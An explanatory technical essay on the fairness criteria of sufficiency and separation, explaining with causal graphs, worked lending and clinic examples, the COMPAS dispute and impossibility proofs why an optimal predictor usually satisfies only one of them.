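# Sufficiency and separation: which fairness criterion an optimal predictor satisfies, and how causal structure decides it

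## Scores, optimal predictors and causal graphs

Algorithmic fairness studies whether rules that make predictions about people treat groups, such as races or sexes, as they should. For example, a bank scores loan applicants by how likely they are to repay, and a clinic scores patients by how likely they are to have a disease. Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical criteria for such scores. Two of the most discussed are sufficiency, which requires that people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group, and separation, which requires that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group. Psychologists debated closely related criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, when they were concerned about bias in school and employment tests.

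Suppose that a lender and a clinic each have the best predictor that anyone could build from the information they hold, so neither is limited by too little data or a badly fitted model. Even these predictors can fail sufficiency or separation, and they need not satisfy the same criterion. Which criterion each one satisfies depends on whether the information is a cause or an effect of the outcome, and on where exactly the groups differ.

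### Features, outcomes, groups and scores

X denotes the features a lender or clinic records about a person. Y is the outcome, equal to 1 if the person repays (or has the disease) and 0 if not. A is the person's group, also called the protected attribute. R is the score, a number between 0 and 1 that a predictor computes from its inputs. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1, written P(Y = 1 | A = a).

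The standard theory behind the letters represents the population as a fixed table, with one row for each kind of person and a weight for how common that kind is, and assumes that predictions don't change it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that real populations change and that predictions can change them. For example, a school that predicts a pupil will drop out may then help the pupil stay, which changes the outcome it predicted.

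The score R and group A are independent, written R ⊥ A, if the score has the same distribution in every group. U and V are conditionally independent given W, written U ⊥ V | W, if, for every value of W, they are independent among people with that value. For example, shoe size and reading ability are dependent across a whole school, because older children have bigger feet and read better. They are independent given age, because shoe size doesn't help predict who reads well among children of the same age.

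If X ⊥ A | Y, then any score computed from X alone, accurate or not, is also independent of A given Y, because the calculation cannot introduce a dependence that X lacks.

### The best possible predictor

Let Z be a predictor's inputs. The Bayes-optimal predictor gives each person the score E[Y | Z], the expected value of Y given those inputs. Since Y is 0 or 1, this equals P(Y = 1 | Z), the share of people with the same inputs who have the outcome.

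To see why nothing beats it, take everyone with the same inputs and let p be the share of them who have the outcome. A predictor must give them all the same score r. Its average squared error on them is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on r, and the other term is zero only at r = p. Expected logarithmic loss is also minimized at r = p, where the loss is defined as −log r if the outcome occurs and −log(1 − r) if it does not. A predictor is therefore optimal only relative to its inputs. If the features are unrelated to the outcome, the optimal predictor gives everyone the population base rate as a score and is of no practical use.

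A lender must still use a threshold to turn the score into a yes or a no. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best threshold is 1/2. If a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns, lending pays only when the score is above 0.9.

The predictor has two forms, and much turns on the difference between them:

- The group-blind predictor is E[Y | X]. It uses the features alone.
- The group-aware predictor is E[Y | X, A]. It uses the features and the group.

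Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, call these the population and the subgroup Bayes-optimal models. A simple formula connects them:

E[Y | X] = Σₐ E[Y | X, A = a] · P(A = a | X).

The group-blind score is an average of the group-aware scores, weighted by how common each group is among people with those features. Suppose that among applicants with a certain credit history, 30% repay in one group and 50% in the other, and the two groups are equally common. The group-blind predictor gives all of them 40%, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second. The group-aware predictor never has the higher expected loss, since a rule that may use A does not have to. The two predictors coincide when A adds no information about the outcome beyond X, that is, when Y ⊥ A | X. They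 also coincide when the features fully determine the group, because the weights are then all 0 or 1. Large sets of features come close to this. As Barocas and colleagues note, many features that each correlate only slightly with sex can together identify it with high accuracy, so removing A from the inputs may change very little.

No finite dataset yields the optimal predictor exactly. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations, most of which will never appear in a lender's records. Learning algorithms fill the gaps with assumptions, such as that similar people have similar outcomes. With a modest number of features and many records, the usual methods are thought to come close to the optimal predictor.

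Studying the optimal predictor isolates problems that more data cannot fix. When a real model has unequal error rates across groups, the cause may be a shortage of data on one of them, and the remedy is to collect more. If the optimal predictor also has unequal error rates, more data will not help. Pfohl and colleagues study problems of this second kind, which remain even with arbitrarily large and fully representative datasets.

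### Causal graphs

A causal graph shows each variable as a point and has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. No path along the arrows may lead from a variable back to itself, so it is called a directed acyclic graph. An arrow means that changing the cause can change the effect, which a correlation alone does not establish. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses the old example of storks and babies. The number of storks may be a good predictor of the birth rate, but a government could not raise the birth rate by breeding storks, so the graph should have no arrow from storks to births.

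An assumption called the Markov condition links the graph to data. Under this condition, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable, which is that variable's distribution conditional on its direct causes. Three small graphs show what follows from this assumption.

In the **chain** U → W → V, U affects V only through W. For example, rain (U) makes a road wet (W), and a wet road lengthens braking distances (V). The joint distribution is P(u) P(w | u) P(v | w), and dividing it by P(u, w) = P(u) P(w | u) gives P(v | u, w) = P(v | w). U and V are therefore independent given W, although they are generally dependent otherwise.

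In a **common cause** graph, U ← W → V, a single variable affects two others, as a child's age (W) affects both shoe size (U) and reading ability (V). The joint distribution is P(w) P(u | w) P(v | w), so U and V are independent given W but generally dependent otherwise.

**The common effect, U → W ← V.** The product is P(u) P(v) P(w | u, v), and summing over w leaves P(u) P(v), so U and V are independent. Fixing W makes them dependent. Suppose two diseases occur independently, each in 10% of people, and a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them and nobody else. Among the hospital's patients, 10% of those with the first disease also have the second, but all of those without the first have the second, since otherwise they would not have been admitted. A common effect is also called a collider, because two arrowheads meet at it.

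Larger graphs combine these pieces, and d-separation is the rule for reading conditional independences off them. Take two variables U and V and a set S of variables to hold fixed. A path is any connected run of arrows between U and V, whichever way the arrows point. S blocks the path if either of these holds somewhere along it:

- the middle variable of a chain or a common cause is in S;
- there is a common effect, and neither it nor anything downstream of it is in S.

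If S blocks every path from U to V, then U ⊥ V | S. The rule for blocking includes anything downstream of W because a consequence of W is evidence about W. For example, studying only people who have a hospital bill has much the same effect as studying only patients.

The rule guarantees independence when every path is blocked, but it does not guarantee dependence when a path is open. An open path normally means dependence, but two open paths can cancel. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, give an example with four variables. V₁ raises V₂ by 3 per unit and V₃ by 2 per unit, while V₄ equals −2V₂ + 3V₃ plus noise. V₁ then affects V₄ by −6 along one path and +6 along the other, so the two variables are independent although the graph connects them. Such exact cancellation is rare unless someone arranges it, and researchers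 usually assume it does not occur, an assumption called faithfulness. Baer and colleagues also stress that several graphs, with arrows pointing in different directions, usually fit the same distribution. Choosing a graph therefore requires knowledge of how the world works as well as data.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

The first thing to settle about any prediction problem is the direction of the arrow between the features X and the outcome Y. In causal prediction, X → Y, the features are causes of the outcome. In anticausal prediction, Y → X, they are its effects. The terms come from Schölkopf and colleagues, who use handwritten digit recognition as an example of anticausal prediction. A person's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movements that produce the image, and the software infers the intended digit from that image. Their causal example is predicting how a cell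 will splice genetic material from its sequence, which is one of the causes of the splicing.

Why should the direction matter, if a predictor only exploits correlations? The answer in the 2012 paper rests on an assumption about mechanisms. The process that turns a cause into its effect, P(effect | cause), generally carries no information about how common each value of the cause is, P(cause). If one of them changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change with it. The reverse conditional, P(cause | effect), has no such stability, as Bayes' rule shows:

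P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P(Y) / P(X).

In an anticausal problem, the mechanism is P(X | Y). The predictor needs P(Y | X), which depends on both that mechanism and the base rate P(Y), so it changes whenever the base rate does. In a causal problem, P(Y | X) is itself the mechanism and can stay the same when the distribution of features changes. This matters for fairness because the same reasoning applies to differences between groups.

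If the assumption holds, extra examples of X without their outcomes should not help in causal problems, where P(X) contains no information about P(Y | X), but may help in anticausal ones. Schölkopf and colleagues reanalysed results from three earlier studies and found support for this. Their argument covers only the simplest case, one cause and one effect with no hidden common cause, and they offer it as a guide rather than a theorem.

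Anticausal problems are common. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf recalls that he and his colleagues began with the causal case in mind, then noticed that classifiers more often seemed to predict causes from effects. Medical diagnosis is mostly anticausal, since diseases produce symptoms and test results. Many tasks are mixed. For example, a doctor who suspects lung disease asks about smoking, a cause, and listens for a cough, an effect. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) develops a method for predicting from both causes and effects. It is still best to begin with the pure cases, because the difference between the two criteria is clearest in them.

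### Where the group belongs in the graph

The obvious way to connect the group, A, to the rest of the graph is to draw an arrow from A to whatever differs between groups. The computer scientist Judea Pearl does this in a well-known diagram of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, drawing one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments.

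Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to drawing causal arrows out of sex. Causal graphs presuppose modularity, meaning that one could in principle alter any one mechanism and leave the others unchanged. An arrow out of sex therefore presupposes that sex is a trait separate from the social facts it causes. On their view, many of those supposed effects, such as being steered toward certain fields of study, are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society, so one cannot remove them and still be talking about the same category. Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour defended the opposite position in a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*.

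Pfohl and colleagues join A to X or to Y with a two-headed arrow, such as A ↔ X, rather than commit to an arrow out of A. The two-headed arrow stands for an unobserved common cause. In A ↔ X, an unrecorded factor such as family wealth or childhood neighbourhood influences the features and is distributed differently in the two groups. Richardson (2014), in *A factorization criterion for acyclic directed mixed graphs*, traces the notation to early path diagrams, where a two-headed arrow marked correlated errors, and explains that graphs of this type represent the independences that remain among the observed variables when others are hidden.

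*Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (2017) sets out the small extension of d-separation needed to read two-headed arrows, which is to count an arrowhead at each end. In A ↔ X → Y, only one arrowhead meets X, so holding X fixed blocks the path. In A ↔ X ← Y, two arrowheads meet at X, which makes X a common effect, so holding it fixed opens the path.

The dispute over arrows matters little here, because A ↔ X → Y and A → X → Y imply the same conditional independences among the three variables, as do A ↔ Y → X and A → Y → X. Someone who thinks race is a cause and someone who thinks that idea is confused will therefore agree on which criterion an optimal predictor satisfies. The two-headed arrow does not fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, however, because A is still an attribute that each person either has or lacks.

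### The lender and the clinic

Two made-up populations will serve as running examples. Each has two groups of equal size, a and b, and a single yes-or-no feature.

For the lender, X is whether an applicant has a steady income and Y is whether the applicant repays. Steady income causes repayment, and the groups differ in how many people have it, so the graph is A ↔ X → Y.

| Loan example | Group a | Group b |
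|---|---|---|
| Have a steady income | 50% | 25% |
| Repay, among those with a steady income | 80% | 80% |
| Repay, among those without | 20% | 20% |

For the clinic, Y is whether a patient has the disease and X is whether a test comes back positive. The disease causes the positive test, and the groups differ in how common the disease is, so the graph is A ↔ Y → X.

| Clinic example | Group a | Group b |
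|---|---|---|
| Are ill | 50% | 20% |
| Test positive, among the ill | 80% | 80% |
| Test positive, among the healthy | 20% | 20% |

The 80% and 20% mean different things in the two tables. The lender's figures are rates of the outcome given the feature, and they are equal across groups because X blocks the only path between A and Y, so Y ⊥ A | X. The clinic's figures are rates of the feature given the outcome, and they are equal across groups because Y blocks the only path between A and X, so X ⊥ A | Y.

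## What sufficiency and separation require

In the lender's population, Y ⊥ A | X, and in the clinic's, X ⊥ A | Y. Replacing the features X with a score R turns the first statement into sufficiency and the second into separation.

Sufficiency is the condition Y ⊥ A | R. Among people with the same score, the outcome is equally common in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b)

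for all groups a and b and every score r that occurs in both.

Separation is the condition R ⊥ A | Y. Among people with the same outcome, the scores have the same distribution in every group:

P(R ≤ r | Y = y, A = a) = P(R ≤ r | Y = y, A = b)

for y = 0 and y = 1 and every r. The two definitions are the same except that Y and R have changed places.

Suppose the lender gives a score of 0.8 to applicants with a steady income and 0.2 to everyone else. In both groups, 80% of applicants who score 0.8 repay and 20% of those who score 0.2 do, so sufficiency holds. But 80% of repayers in group a score 0.8, compared with 57% in group b, so separation fails. Now suppose the clinic uses its test result as the score, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. In both groups, 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones score 1, so separation holds. But sufficiency fails, because a patient who tests positive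 has an 80% chance of being ill in group a and a 50% chance in group b.

The two criteria matter to people in different positions. A loan officer sees a score and wants to know how likely the applicant is to repay. Under sufficiency, the officer can read the score the same way for everyone. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that without sufficiency, the officer has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. An applicant who would repay cares whether equally reliable people in the other group get better scores, which separation rules out. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) likewise associates sufficiency with the decision-maker and separation with the person under assessment. The applicant's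 comparison depends on who will repay, which nobody knows when the lender decides, so a lender can make it only afterwards, from records of past loans.

### Calibration and predictive parity

Both criteria are closely related to others with similar names, some of which apply to scores and some to yes-or-no decisions. A decision's true positive rate is the share of people with Y = 1 who are selected, and its false positive rate is the share of people with Y = 0 who are selected. Its precision is the share of selected people who have Y = 1.

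| Condition | What must be equal across groups | Relation to the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | The outcome rate at each score r, which must also equal r | Implies sufficiency |
| Predictive parity | Precision | Half of sufficiency for a decision |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | Separation for a decision |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | Half of equalized odds |
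| Balance for the positive and negative classes | Mean score among people with Y = 1, and among people with Y = 0 | Follows from separation |

A score can satisfy sufficiency without being calibrated. If the lender relabels every 0.8 as 0.95, the new score overstates those people's chance of repaying by the same amount in both groups, so sufficiency still holds. Let ℓ(r) be the outcome rate among people with score r. Under sufficiency this rate is the same in every group, so replacing each score r with ℓ(r) calibrates the score within groups. Barocas and colleagues give this proof in *Classification* and conclude that sufficiency and calibration within groups are essentially equivalent.

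Calibration over the whole population is a weaker property. The group-blind score of 40% in the earlier credit-history example is right for those applicants taken together but wrong for each group.

A decision has only two values, so it satisfies sufficiency when outcome rates are equal across groups both among the people selected and among the people rejected. Predictive parity requires equal rates only among those selected. If 80% of borrowers repay in both groups, but 20% of rejected applicants in one group and 40% in the other would have repaid, the lending decisions satisfy predictive parity but not sufficiency.

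Researchers use these terms differently. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use "predictive parity" for both equalities together and note that other researchers use it for equal precision alone. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) applies sufficiency to decisions. Calibration does not guarantee sufficiency in this sense when the groups have different distributions of scores.

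Some of these conditions come from psychologists' debate over test bias. According to *Classification*, Anne Cleary proposed in 1966 that a test is unbiased if knowing a student's group does not improve a linear prediction of the outcome from the test score. This is a weaker form of sufficiency. In 1971, Einhorn and Bass considered equal precision, and Darlington expressed relaxed versions of sufficiency and separation as correlations.

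### Equalized odds, equal opportunity and equal mean scores

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced the name "equalized odds" for separation. Their definition covers scores as well as decisions, but most researchers now use the term for decisions. They also proposed a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, for cases where one outcome, such as repaying a loan, is desirable. A lender satisfies equal opportunity if applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, even if that chance differs between groups for applicants who would default.

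Equal accuracy is not enough for either condition. Grazioso and colleagues imagine two men and two women, with one person of each sex able to repay. A lender that approves both men and neither woman is right half the time for each sex. Its true positive rate is 100% for men and zero for women.

Separation requires the groups to have equal mean scores within each outcome class, which Kleinberg and colleagues call balance for the positive and negative classes, but equal means don't guarantee separation. Suppose every repayer in one group scores 0.6, while half the repayers in the other group score 0.3 and half score 0.9. Both means are 0.6, but all the repayers in the first group pass a cutoff of 0.5 and only half of those in the second do.

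A score can also fail separation while a decision based on it satisfies equalized odds. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) gives an example with two groups of 50 people each. In group 1, 40 people have the outcome, and in group 2, 10 do. A decision selects everyone with the outcome and a fifth of the people without it, so its error rates are the same in both groups. It selects 42 people in group 1, of whom 40 have the outcome, and 18 in group 2, of whom 10 do.

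If those people get scores of 40/42 (about 0.95) in group 1 and 10/18 (about 0.56) in group 2, and everyone else gets 0, the score is calibrated within groups, and a cutoff of 0.5 reproduces the decision. But the score fails separation, because people who have the outcome get about 0.95 in group 1 and about 0.56 in group 2. A cutoff of 0.7 would select nobody in group 2.

Equal error rates at a single cutoff are therefore a much weaker property than separation of the score. The theorems that normally rule out satisfying both criteria at once concern a single score or a single decision, so they don't exclude a calibrated score combined with a decision that has equal error rates. The post's author expects such cases to be very rare in practice.

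### Extreme scores

A perfect predictor gives 1 to everyone who will have the outcome and 0 to everyone else, so R = Y. It satisfies both criteria whatever the base rates are, because once either the score or the outcome is known, group membership adds no information about the other. If base rates differ between groups, this predictor violates demographic parity, which Hardt and colleagues consider an objection to that criterion.

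At the opposite extreme, a lender could give every applicant the same score. Separation holds because the score has the same distribution in any set of people, as it would if the lender drew scores at random. Since everyone has the same score, sufficiency requires the groups to have equal base rates. It fails in the loan example, where 50% of group a and 35% of group b repay.

The lender could instead give each applicant the base rate of their group as a score, 0.5 in group a and 0.35 in group b. Half the people who score 0.5 repay, and 35% of those who score 0.35 do, so the score is calibrated within groups and satisfies sufficiency, even though it uses only the applicant's group. It fails separation, because a repayer in group a scores higher than a repayer in group b.

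A lender could exploit this by scoring group a by income, at 0.8 or 0.2, while giving everyone in group b 0.35. With a cutoff of 0.5, half of group a gets loans and nobody in group b does, even though the quarter of group b with a steady income are as likely to repay as the successful applicants in group a. The scores are still calibrated within both groups. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) makes the general point that sufficiency does not prevent discrimination, because a scorer can mix a group's high-risk and low-risk members and give them all an intermediate score.

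Each criterion can therefore hold for a score that is useless for telling individuals apart. Sufficiency requires only that people with the same score have the same distribution of outcomes in every group, and separation requires only that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group.

### What a common cutoff does

Suppose a lender uses the same cutoff t for everyone, so the decision D is 1 if R is above t and 0 otherwise.

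If the score R satisfies separation, so does a decision that applies the same cutoff t to every group. Separation makes P(R > t | Y = y, A = a) the same in every group, and this probability is the true positive rate when y = 1 and the false positive rate when y = 0. Hardt and colleagues note that any other decision based on R alone also satisfies separation. A decision may not satisfy it if the lender uses different cutoffs for different groups.

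Sufficiency usually does not survive. Take a score that is calibrated within groups and a cutoff of 0.5. Among the people above the cutoff in one group, half score 0.6 and half score 0.9. In the other group, four fifths score 0.6 and one fifth score 0.9. The precision of the decision is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75

in the first group and

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

in the second. Every score was accurate and everyone faced the same cutoff, but a "yes" now means a 75% chance of the outcome for one group and a 66% chance for the other.

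In general, when a score is calibrated within groups,

P(Y = 1 | R > t, A = a) = E[R | R > t, A = a].

With calibrated scores, precision is the average score of the people selected, so it depends on how far above the cutoff they are. Likewise, the outcome rate among the people rejected is their average score. Calibration fixes the outcome rate at each score but not how many people in each group have that score.

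More accurate scores would not solve the problem, because it arises even when the score is the true probability of the outcome given the features and the group, as Benger and Ligett point out. In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) prove that no method using a single cutoff can in general equalize precision across groups. They contrast this result with the belief that a decision-maker who has calibrated scores can safely ignore group membership. Converting scores to yes-or-no decisions discards different information in each group, so membership becomes informative again for anyone who sees only the decision. An employer who knows only that two candidates passed a screening test has a reason to prefer the one from the group with higher precision, even though group membership would not matter if the employer could see the scores. Some methods can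 restore sufficiency after the cutoff, but they have drawbacks.

There are exceptions. The lender's score takes only the values 0.8 and 0.2, so a cutoff between them loses no information, and 80% of approved applicants repay in both groups. Precision also stays equal if the average score above the cutoff happens to be the same in each group.

### ROC curves and matching frequencies

Separation has a graphical form. Plot a decision's false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. As a lender lowers its cutoff, the point moves from the bottom left corner, where nobody gets a loan, to the top right, where everyone does. The path it traces is the ROC curve, short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal processing. Hardt and colleagues draw one curve for each group:

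C_a(t) = ( P(R > t | A = a, Y = 0), P(R > t | A = a, Y = 1) ).

The two coordinates, taken over all cutoffs t, determine the distribution of scores among people without the outcome and among people with it. Separation therefore holds exactly when C_a(t) = C_b(t) at every t, a condition they call identical ROC curves.

Separation requires more than matching ROC curves, because matching curves can reach the same points at different cutoffs. Suppose a score from 0 to 100 satisfies separation, and someone then adds 10 points for everyone in group a. The two groups' ROC curves still match. But the error rates that group b has at a cutoff of 50 now occur in group a at a cutoff of 60, so a common cutoff favours group a. A lender can undo the change by setting the cutoff 10 points higher for group a. To check separation from a plot of the curves, a reader therefore also needs to know which cutoff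 produced each point.

Hardt and colleagues call sufficiency "matching frequencies" because people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group. An ROC curve cannot show whether these frequencies match. The outcome rate at a given score depends on the group's base rate, and an ROC curve contains no information about base rates because it describes scores separately for people with and without the outcome.

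Hardt and colleagues also interpret sufficiency less favourably than Kleinberg and colleagues do. If frequencies match, the score already contains everything useful that the group reveals about the outcome, and in this sense is "optimally dependent" on the group. Adding the group would not improve the prediction, so the best decision based on both uses the score alone. They therefore treat matching frequencies as a sign that a score exploits the protected attribute for accuracy, not as a safeguard against discrimination. This fits the base-rate score, which consists of nothing but the group. It fits the lender's original score less well, since that score uses only income and satisfies sufficiency because group membership adds no information about repayment once income is known.

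American credit scores from 2003 came fairly close to sufficiency but fell well short of separation. Hardt and colleagues analysed a sample of 301,536 scores, counting people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The ROC curves differed by race, and the scores predicted default best for white people. With the same cutoff of 620 for everyone, a usual threshold for the best loan rates, black people who would not default qualified much less often than white or Asian people who would not. In data from the same Federal Reserve study, *Classification* finds that the share of people who did not default at a given score was reasonably similar across races.

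### More than two classes or groups

The statements Y ⊥ A | R and R ⊥ A | Y make sense for any number of outcomes and groups. Related criteria that refer to "positive" and "negative" cases need adapting when there are more than two outcomes. Grazioso and colleagues set out versions for decisions that sort people into several classes, such as routine, urgent and emergency hospital patients.

Equalized odds then requires, for every true class j and every assigned class k, that the share of people in class j whom the decision puts in class k is the same in each group. A weaker condition, diagonal equality, compares only correct assignments. It fails if a hospital recognises 90% of emergencies in one group and 60% in another. Diagonal equality can hold even when the errors differ greatly. Among borrowers who belong in a middle credit tier, a bank might place the same share correctly in each group,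 but mistakenly reject 15% of them in one group and 45% in another, and put the rest of those it misclassifies in the top tier. If, for each true class, every type of error is equally common in every group, full equalized odds holds, because the shares for each true class add up to one and so the correct share must be equal too.

The paper's version of predictive parity requires equal precision across groups for each assigned class. With two classes, this is the same as sufficiency for the decision. With three or more, it is weaker because it does not compare the true classes of wrongly assigned people across groups. To handle several protected attributes at once, the paper treats each combination, such as foreign women, as a separate group. These groups can be small, which makes their rates hard to estimate.

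Auditors often avoid multi-class definitions by comparing one class with all the others combined. Grazioso and colleagues tested this shortcut on two datasets and found that it usually understated disparities, by as much as 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. That shortfall came from data on students who dropped out, remained enrolled or graduated, with groups defined by gender and international status. The largest gap in precision between groups was 0.63 across the three classes, but 0.23 for a model that predicted only whether students dropped out. Part of the shortfall arises because the multi-class figure is the largest gap for any class, while the binary figure covers only one class.

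## Why the two criteria cannot usually hold together

The lender's score satisfies sufficiency but fails separation, while the clinic's does the reverse. In 2016, a public dispute broke out over a score that American courts relied on. One side in effect demanded separation and the other sufficiency, and researchers soon proved that no score could have met both demands.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to criminal records. Its analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, counted any score above 4 as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The main comparison covered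 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among those rated low risk | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk rating, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than their Black counterparts to get a low one. The ratings therefore violated equalized odds for both kinds of error.

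Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, pointed to the fourth row. A higher-risk rating meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for either race, so the tool satisfied predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica argued that calibration was the right test and found that COMPAS passed it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data and found that both sides' factual claims were correct. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had similar precision for both races at every cutoff from 4 upwards, but its error rates differed at all cutoffs. They were far apart even at 7, the cutoff that some critics thought ProPublica should have used.

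In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica accepted that the tool might look unbiased to its customers, who were mainly judges, but objected that it looked very different to defendants, especially those it had wrongly classed as future criminals.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a data-processing error in these figures that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts precision, which depends on the proportion of reoffenders in the data. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction.

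### A proof from two ways of factoring

Suppose that a score satisfies both criteria and that every combination of score, outcome and group has positive probability. The probability that a member of group a has score r and outcome y factors in two ways:

P(r | y, a) P(y | a) = P(y | r, a) P(r | a).

Separation removes a from the first factor on the left, and sufficiency removes it from the first factor on the right:

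P(r | y) P(y | a) = P(y | r) P(r | a).

Since P(r | y) = P(r, y) / P(y) and P(y | r) = P(r, y) / P(r), the term P(r, y) appears on both sides. It is positive, so it cancels, leaving

P(y | a) / P(y) = P(r | a) / P(r)

for every score r and every outcome y. Multiply both sides by P(r) and add up over all scores. The left side becomes P(y | a) / P(y) and the right side becomes 1, so P(y | a) = P(y). The groups have equal base rates.

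In fact the group tells us nothing at all about the pair (R, Y), because

P(r, y | a) = P(r | y) P(y | a) = P(r | y) P(y) = P(r, y).

Under the positivity condition, a score can therefore satisfy both criteria only if it satisfies demographic parity and the groups have the same base rates.

Because the clinic's test satisfies separation, a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by the same factor in both groups, 80/20 = 4. The odds start at 1 to 1 in group a, where half the patients are ill, and at 1 to 4 in group b, where a fifth are. A positive result raises them to 4 to 1 in group a, an 80% chance of illness, and to 1 to 1 in group b, a 50% chance. Sufficiency requires these chances to be equal, so a positive result would have to be stronger evidence of illness in group b than in group a, which is incompatible with separation.

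### How perfect prediction escapes

The proof uses positivity only to cancel P(r, y). With a perfect predictor, R = Y, so a score of 1 with an outcome of 0, or the reverse, has probability zero. For those two pairs, the equation before the cancellation is 0 = 0 and does not constrain base rates. The other two pairs give only P(Y = 1 | a) / P(Y = 1) = P(R = 1 | a) / P(R = 1) and the same equation for 0, which are true of any perfect predictor.

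When a yes-or-no outcome occurs in some but not all members of each group, both criteria can hold only if base rates are equal or the predictor is perfect. Suppose that at just one score, some people have the outcome and some do not. The cancellation then works for both outcomes at that score, so P(Y = 1 | a) / P(Y = 1) and P(Y = 0 | a) / P(Y = 0) both equal P(r | a) / P(r). Because the probabilities of the two outcomes sum to 1 both within group a and overall, this shared ratio must be 1. Every group therefore has the same base rate. Even a predictor that is certain and correct about 99% of people, but unsure about the rest, can satisfy both criteria only if base rates are equal.

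Outcomes with more than two values allow less trivial exceptions. Benger and Ligett construct one in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, restated here in terms of loans. Each borrower has three loans, and the outcome is which of them the borrower repays, so it has eight possible values. Members of one group repay each loan independently with probability 1/2, and members of the other with probability 1/4. The score is the number of loans repaid.

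Separation holds because the outcome determines the score. Sufficiency holds because, among borrowers who repay exactly two loans, the three possible pairs are equally common within each group. The groups still differ in their outcomes, and the score is not a perfect predictor because it does not determine which two loans a borrower repays. Positivity fails because each outcome can occur with only one score.

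### Equal mean scores are enough for a conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the conflict remains even if separation is weakened to balance for the positive and negative classes, which requires only that the groups have equal mean scores within each class. A score that is calibrated within groups can satisfy both balance conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

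The proof adds up scores. Let p be a group's base rate, m₁ the mean score of its members with Y = 1, and m₀ the mean score of those with Y = 0. Calibration makes the group's mean score equal to its base rate, because at each score r a fraction r of the people have the outcome. Hence

(1 − p) m₀ + p m₁ = p, or (1 − p) m₀ = p (1 − m₁).

If m₁ = 1, then m₀ = 0. Everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0, which is perfect prediction. If m₁ is below 1, dividing gives

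p / (1 − p) = m₀ / (1 − m₁).

Balance makes the right side the same in both groups, so their base rates must be the same too.

The lender's score is calibrated, so it has to fail balance. Repayers have an average score of 0.68 in group a and 0.54 in group b, and defaulters average 0.32 and 0.25. Group b, which has the lower base rate, has lower average scores among both repayers and defaulters, even though the lender treats everyone with the same income alike.

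The theorem applies to scores from any source, including a human judge, and it holds even when the features fully reveal a person's group. Kleinberg and colleagues show that meeting the conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Equal base rates remove the conflict, because a score that gives everybody the base rate then satisfies both criteria. That score is useless for telling people apart, however, and other scores may still satisfy neither criterion.

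### An identity for yes-or-no decisions

For a decision, the conflict comes down to counting. In a group with base rate p, the people whom the decision wrongly selects make up a share FPR × (1 − p) of the group, where FPR is the false positive rate. Those it rightly selects make up (1 − FNR) × p, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the precision, then wrong selections stand to right ones as 1 − PPV to PPV:

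(1 − PPV) / PPV = FPR (1 − p) / ((1 − FNR) p).

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only exception is when neither group has any false positives.

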